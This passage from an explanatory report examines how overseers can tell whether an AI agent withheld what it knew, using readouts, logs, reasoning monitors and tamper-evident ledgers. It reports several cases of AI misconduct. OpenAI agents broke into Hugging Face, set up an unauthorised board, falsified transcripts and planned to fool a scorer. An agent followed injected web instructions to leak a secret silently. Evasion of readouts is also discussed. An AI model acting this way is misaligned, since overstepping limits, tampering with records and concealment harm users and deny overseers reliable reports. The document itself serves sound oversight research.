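| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.739 | 0.338 | 0.176 | 0.476 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.895 | 0.245 | 0.391 | 0.438 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.962 | 0.163 | 0.659 | 0.369 |

These changes are modest for a test that sounds accurate, mainly because the readout gives a positive result for 30% of ignorant agents. If that rate were 3%, a positive result would raise q from 0.5 to 0.97 and lower the threshold to 0.16. The readout also has a drawback, because the 15% of informed agents that get a negative result can then hide more than before. At a starting q of 0.9, informed agents withhold 19% of their scores on average with the readout and 24% without it.

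Real overseers would usually do worse than this, because the rates of 0.85 and 0.30 come from checking the readout against an answer key. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a case where the overseer has no such key, because a model reviewing code holds back the flaws that are hardest to find. That overseer would have to rely on something like Dingeto's gap detector. If the detector's scores for hidden and unknown answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the overseer sets the cut-off halfway between them, the weakest detector result, 72%, corresponds to a rise in q from 0.5 to 0.66 and a threshold of 0.37. The strongest, 89%, corresponds to a rise in q to 0.81 and a threshold of 0.30.

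A readout that identifies the answer itself would work like the earlier checks that recover a hidden score. An agent that expects such a readout may withhold more, but the developer still ends up knowing more.

The worst case is a model that someone, without the developer's knowledge, has trained to evade the readout. At the rates Dingeto measured for such a model, 0.34 and 0.31, a negative result is almost uninformative and should leave q at 0.49. A developer who trusts the usual rates will lower q to 0.18, and the agent can then safely hide any score below 0.48.

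## What logs can show about what a deployed system knew

An overseer without a readout they trust may still have a log, a stored record of what a system received, retrieved, wrote and did. If the coding agent ran its test and got 0.2, the log should contain the command and the number. What a log proves depends on whether the agent's knowledge was in its context, in the model's weights or only in its internal activity.

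### A test score in the log

The test score is the easiest case. Suppose the developer receives a report without a score and opens the log of the session.

| What the log contains | What this shows about the agent |
|---|---|
| The model received the score before it wrote the report | It had the score and could have attached it |
| The test saved the score to a file that the agent never opened | It could have obtained the score but did not have it |
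| The model received the score early on, and the software later cut that part of the session to save space | It had the score once, but perhaps not when it wrote the report |
| The test crashed | It had no score, but it did have a sign of trouble |
| No trace of a test | It had no score, if the log is complete |

The first row shows that the agent left out the score, but not why. The agent may have lost track of one number among thousands of lines. A developer with many logs could tell forgetting from leaving scores out on purpose by comparing how often agents leave out high and low scores.

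The last row is a rare case in which logs can prove ignorance. The score of a newly written module does not exist until a test produces it, so the model cannot have learned it in training. If the score never appeared in the text the model received, the agent had no score to report.

This proof weakens quickly if the log has gaps. Suppose agents run the test on 90% of hand-offs and the log misses one test in ten. Out of 1,000 hand-offs, 100 have no test and 90 have a test that the log missed. Before reading the report, a developer who finds no test in the log should therefore still put q at 0.47. (This and the other worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

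Such a log would still be very useful. In the uniform example, agents that expected the developer to read it after every silence would hide scores below 0.42, up from 0.24 without a log. But the developer would recover nine out of ten hidden scores, so only about 4 scores per 100 hand-offs would stay hidden, compared with 22 without a log. These figures assume that gaps in the log are random, and not more common for bad modules that crash.

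### Facts the model may already have

Suppose the module uses a library with a known fault, and the log shows that the agent fetched a page describing it. The agent had access to the description, but it may have fetched the page only for the installation command further down. The retrieval alone does not show that the agent connected the fault to its own module.

The agent's next actions are better evidence. If it switched to an older version of the library that lacks the fault, or added a check for the input that triggers the fault, it very probably understood the problem. If its report then leaves out the fault, the omission is hard to explain by ignorance.

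If the agent never fetched the page, the developer learns much less, because the model may have learned about the fault in training. Even unlearning may not rule this out. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous facts about cybersecurity rather than remove them.

The developer could question the model afterwards about the library, or apply a readout like Dingeto's. Both methods require access to the model that wrote the module, and a log may not record which model that was.

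### Matching the log to a model

Logs usually record the model name that the developer's software requested, but providers can change which model they serve under that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek has used for several versions of its model since May 2024. Two logs a year apart could show the same name for models with different knowledge.

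Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and programming interfaces of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They found that none gave outsiders a way to trace a model's response to the safety evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered version names | 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
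| Documentation of how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A central list of which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Public information linking a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

The study covers only what outsiders can see, so the providers may well be able to make the match. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence, and the two searched for counterexamples before giving every provider a zero.

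Developers can avoid part of the problem by requesting a dated model version and storing its name in the log. But a provider can still change the instructions it adds to every request, the tools a model can use, or the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Any of these changes could affect how often an agent runs its test, even if the weights stay the same.

Suppose an evaluation found that agents run the test on 90% of hand-offs, and a later, unannounced change cut this to 50%. A developer who relied on the evaluation would overestimate q and value silent modules at 0.24, when their true average would be 0.43.

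Outsiders could look for such changes by testing the models themselves, but six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses, which may discourage such testing.

### Reasoning that the log leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and logs often store this text. If the coding agent writes that it will leave out the score because the score is low, the developer has direct evidence of what the agent knew and why it left the score out. The developer can conclude little if the agent never mentions the score in its reasoning, because a model can use information without writing about it.

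Models seem to be getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A text log can still help investigators study reasoning that the agent didn't write down, if someone has saved the model's weights. Apart from small numerical differences, a model's internal activity depends only on its weights and the text it processes. An investigator who has the weights and the complete text can therefore recompute the activity from when the agent wrote its report, and then try to interpret it.

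*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. One copy of the model under study turns a recording of that activity into a description in ordinary language, and a second copy tries to rebuild the recording from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt recording is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

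Researchers used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. They confirmed such findings with other methods. Confirmation matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a description could include a plausible detail that the second copy has learned to ignore.

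The developer would also want to know whether the agent could have reported what the tool found. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that models keep a small set of internal representations available for reporting and reasoning, separate from a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the agent represents a bug in the module only in its automatic processing, it is closer to ignorant than to withholding. A readout limited to the reportable representations would therefore fit the disclosure game better than one that detects any trace of a fact.

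According to Lindsey, some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate a system's internal activity into text, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer should treat an alert from one of these monitors as a reason to rerun the test, but not take the lack of an alert as proof that the agent had nothing to report.

Another of Anthropic's monitors relies on what the model writes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude to assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

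That system looks for misuse by users. If a developer used a similar question to find withheld evidence, the answer would be another report from the same model that may be withholding it. The main advantage of asking then, rather than weeks later, is that the model still has the whole session in its context.

### What transcripts showed about OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their assigned tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack.

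In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out what the agents had been thinking. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had set up.

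The transcripts are good evidence that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task.

Yet the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some of these wrote that reporting was not their job. Others wrote that they had no way to do it, though they had not looked for one. Neither reason resembles a seller's motive for hiding bad news to get a better price. The transcripts can't show whether the remaining agents never considered alerting a human or considered it without writing it down.

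The written reasoning also showed why many agents did not simply submit the code that counted as proof of success, even though they had worked out how to generate it. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating, so they researched ways to alter the transcripts. OpenAI ran no such scorer. A log of commands alone would have shown the tampering but not the reason for it.

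Motives were harder to determine. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks. When it had to pick a main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, and they did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

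The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

This tampering technique did not let an agent see any output that was missing from its transcript. A coding agent could use it to make a false score look like the result of a real test, so the developer would have to rerun the test to establish whether the score was real. But the developer could still rely on the log to establish what the agent had received, including every score it had seen.

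Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the software environments sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and some agents seem to have saved notes there for this reason. An agent could therefore lose a fact and later read it again somewhere its transcript did not cover.

The investigators used the message board to estimate how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. A developer could test a coding agent's log in the same way, by checking whether it records the actions behind a random sample of charges for computing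 time.

No one could read this much text in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

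The investigators saw no specific evidence that the omission was intentional, but they write that they might not have noticed if an analysis agent had lied. They were in much the same position as the developer with a silent coding agent. An overseer who uses AI to read logs again has trouble telling concealment from ignorance, this time in the AI reading the logs, unless the overseer checks samples by hand or gives the same logs to an unrelated model.

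Internal readouts might have settled some of these questions, but the investigators could not run any on the main model, an internal research model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This probably made the model safer to keep, but nobody could then recompute its internal activity from the transcripts or ask it further questions.

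Logs also came too late to prevent the attack, since a log can change an overseer's decision only if someone reads it first. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's own estimate that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the monitor had been running.

### Records that a provider cannot quietly change

OpenAI's agents themselves tampered with transcripts, but the company that runs an agent usually has far more control over the logs. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) describe a system they designed that makes it hard for a provider to hide log entries. It is meant to protect users' private data through a rule they call "confine or declare", under which the data stays inside a sealed computing environment unless the system first declares what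 it will send out, to whom and why.

The system works in this order:

1. Before sending any data out, the agent's software submits a declaration to a ledger, which runs in a second sealed environment.
2. The ledger adds the declaration to a permanent record and confirms this.
3. Only then does the software send the data.
4. The user can later retrieve all declarations about their data. If any are missing or altered, the user gets an error message.

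A provider might try to write declarations to one ledger and show the user another. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own secret key, and the user checks which ledger the agent's software is tied to before handing over any data. Records from a different ledger would carry the wrong signature. In a test with frequent calls to outside services, declarations increased task time by only 0.44%.

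Shiina and colleagues demonstrate the system with an agent that has a user's secret and instructions not to share it. The user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains hidden instructions to send the secret to another address and not to mention doing so, and the agent follows them. Its answer gives only the opening hours, which may be correct. The user learns of the leak from the declaration.

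The ledger records what leaves the system, so it would not capture a coding agent's test score. A similar ledger could record everything that enters the model's context, before the model receives it. It would need to cover more than the test tool's output, because an agent might run the test on another machine and read the result from there. If the user could retrieve the complete record without an error and it contained no score, that would prove the agent had none.

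In the design of Shiina and colleagues, this proof would require users to trust the makers of the sealed hardware, and to review the software or rely on someone who has. The design also assumes that a provider will not tamper if users can detect it. A provider could still lose the records or refuse to supply them, but the user would then see a failure instead of an empty log.

### Who controls the records

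Without such a system, the company holding a log can withhold it, much as an agent can withhold a score. In the uniform model, a vendor could hide the worst 41% of its logs if outsiders thought vendors kept half of them, but only the worst 9% if outsiders knew vendors kept 99%.

Requiring vendors to keep logs would therefore put pressure on them even if they didn't have to publish the logs, because a silent vendor could no longer pass for one that had kept none. If vendors only had to hand over logs that already existed, they might stop keeping them, just as agents in the earlier example stopped running tests when they had to disclose every score.

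The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes a duty of the first kind. It requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Writing software does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Act's requirements for general-purpose models cover documentation, transparency and monitoring after release. They object that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation.

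When companies let outsiders investigate, they usually set the terms. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed on seven questions with them in advance and could redact non-public information. It first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected, then supplied a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps. They state that, apart from what their text notes, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

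*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, drew on less evidence because it used only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Such a veto still makes missing reviews hard to interpret, because the public can't tell a review that a company blocked from one that never took place.

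Courts can order a company to produce its records, but people who need them often fail to get such an order. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe one reason in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. In US and other litigation, a court may refuse access because the person asking has not shown why it is necessary, even though only the records could show that. Companies also cite trade secrets, user privacy and the cost of producing the material. In the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI, the parties have disputed which logs the companies must keep.

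The clearest figures concern source code, not logs. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone sought the code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order its disclosure in 21 of them. In one case where a court did grant access, the defence could point to a similar program whose code an earlier court order had made available. An audit of that code had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. Without the earlier disclosure, the defence would have had much less to support its request.

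Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot examine a model's internals might learn as much from user logs, permission to query the model and enough computing power to run tests. A developer without the coding agent's session log, for example, could query the same version of the agent many times to see how often it runs the test and which scores it reports.

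Such substitutes can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to analyse transcripts they already had. A developer or claimant who wins access to logs on that scale may still be unable to afford to analyse them.
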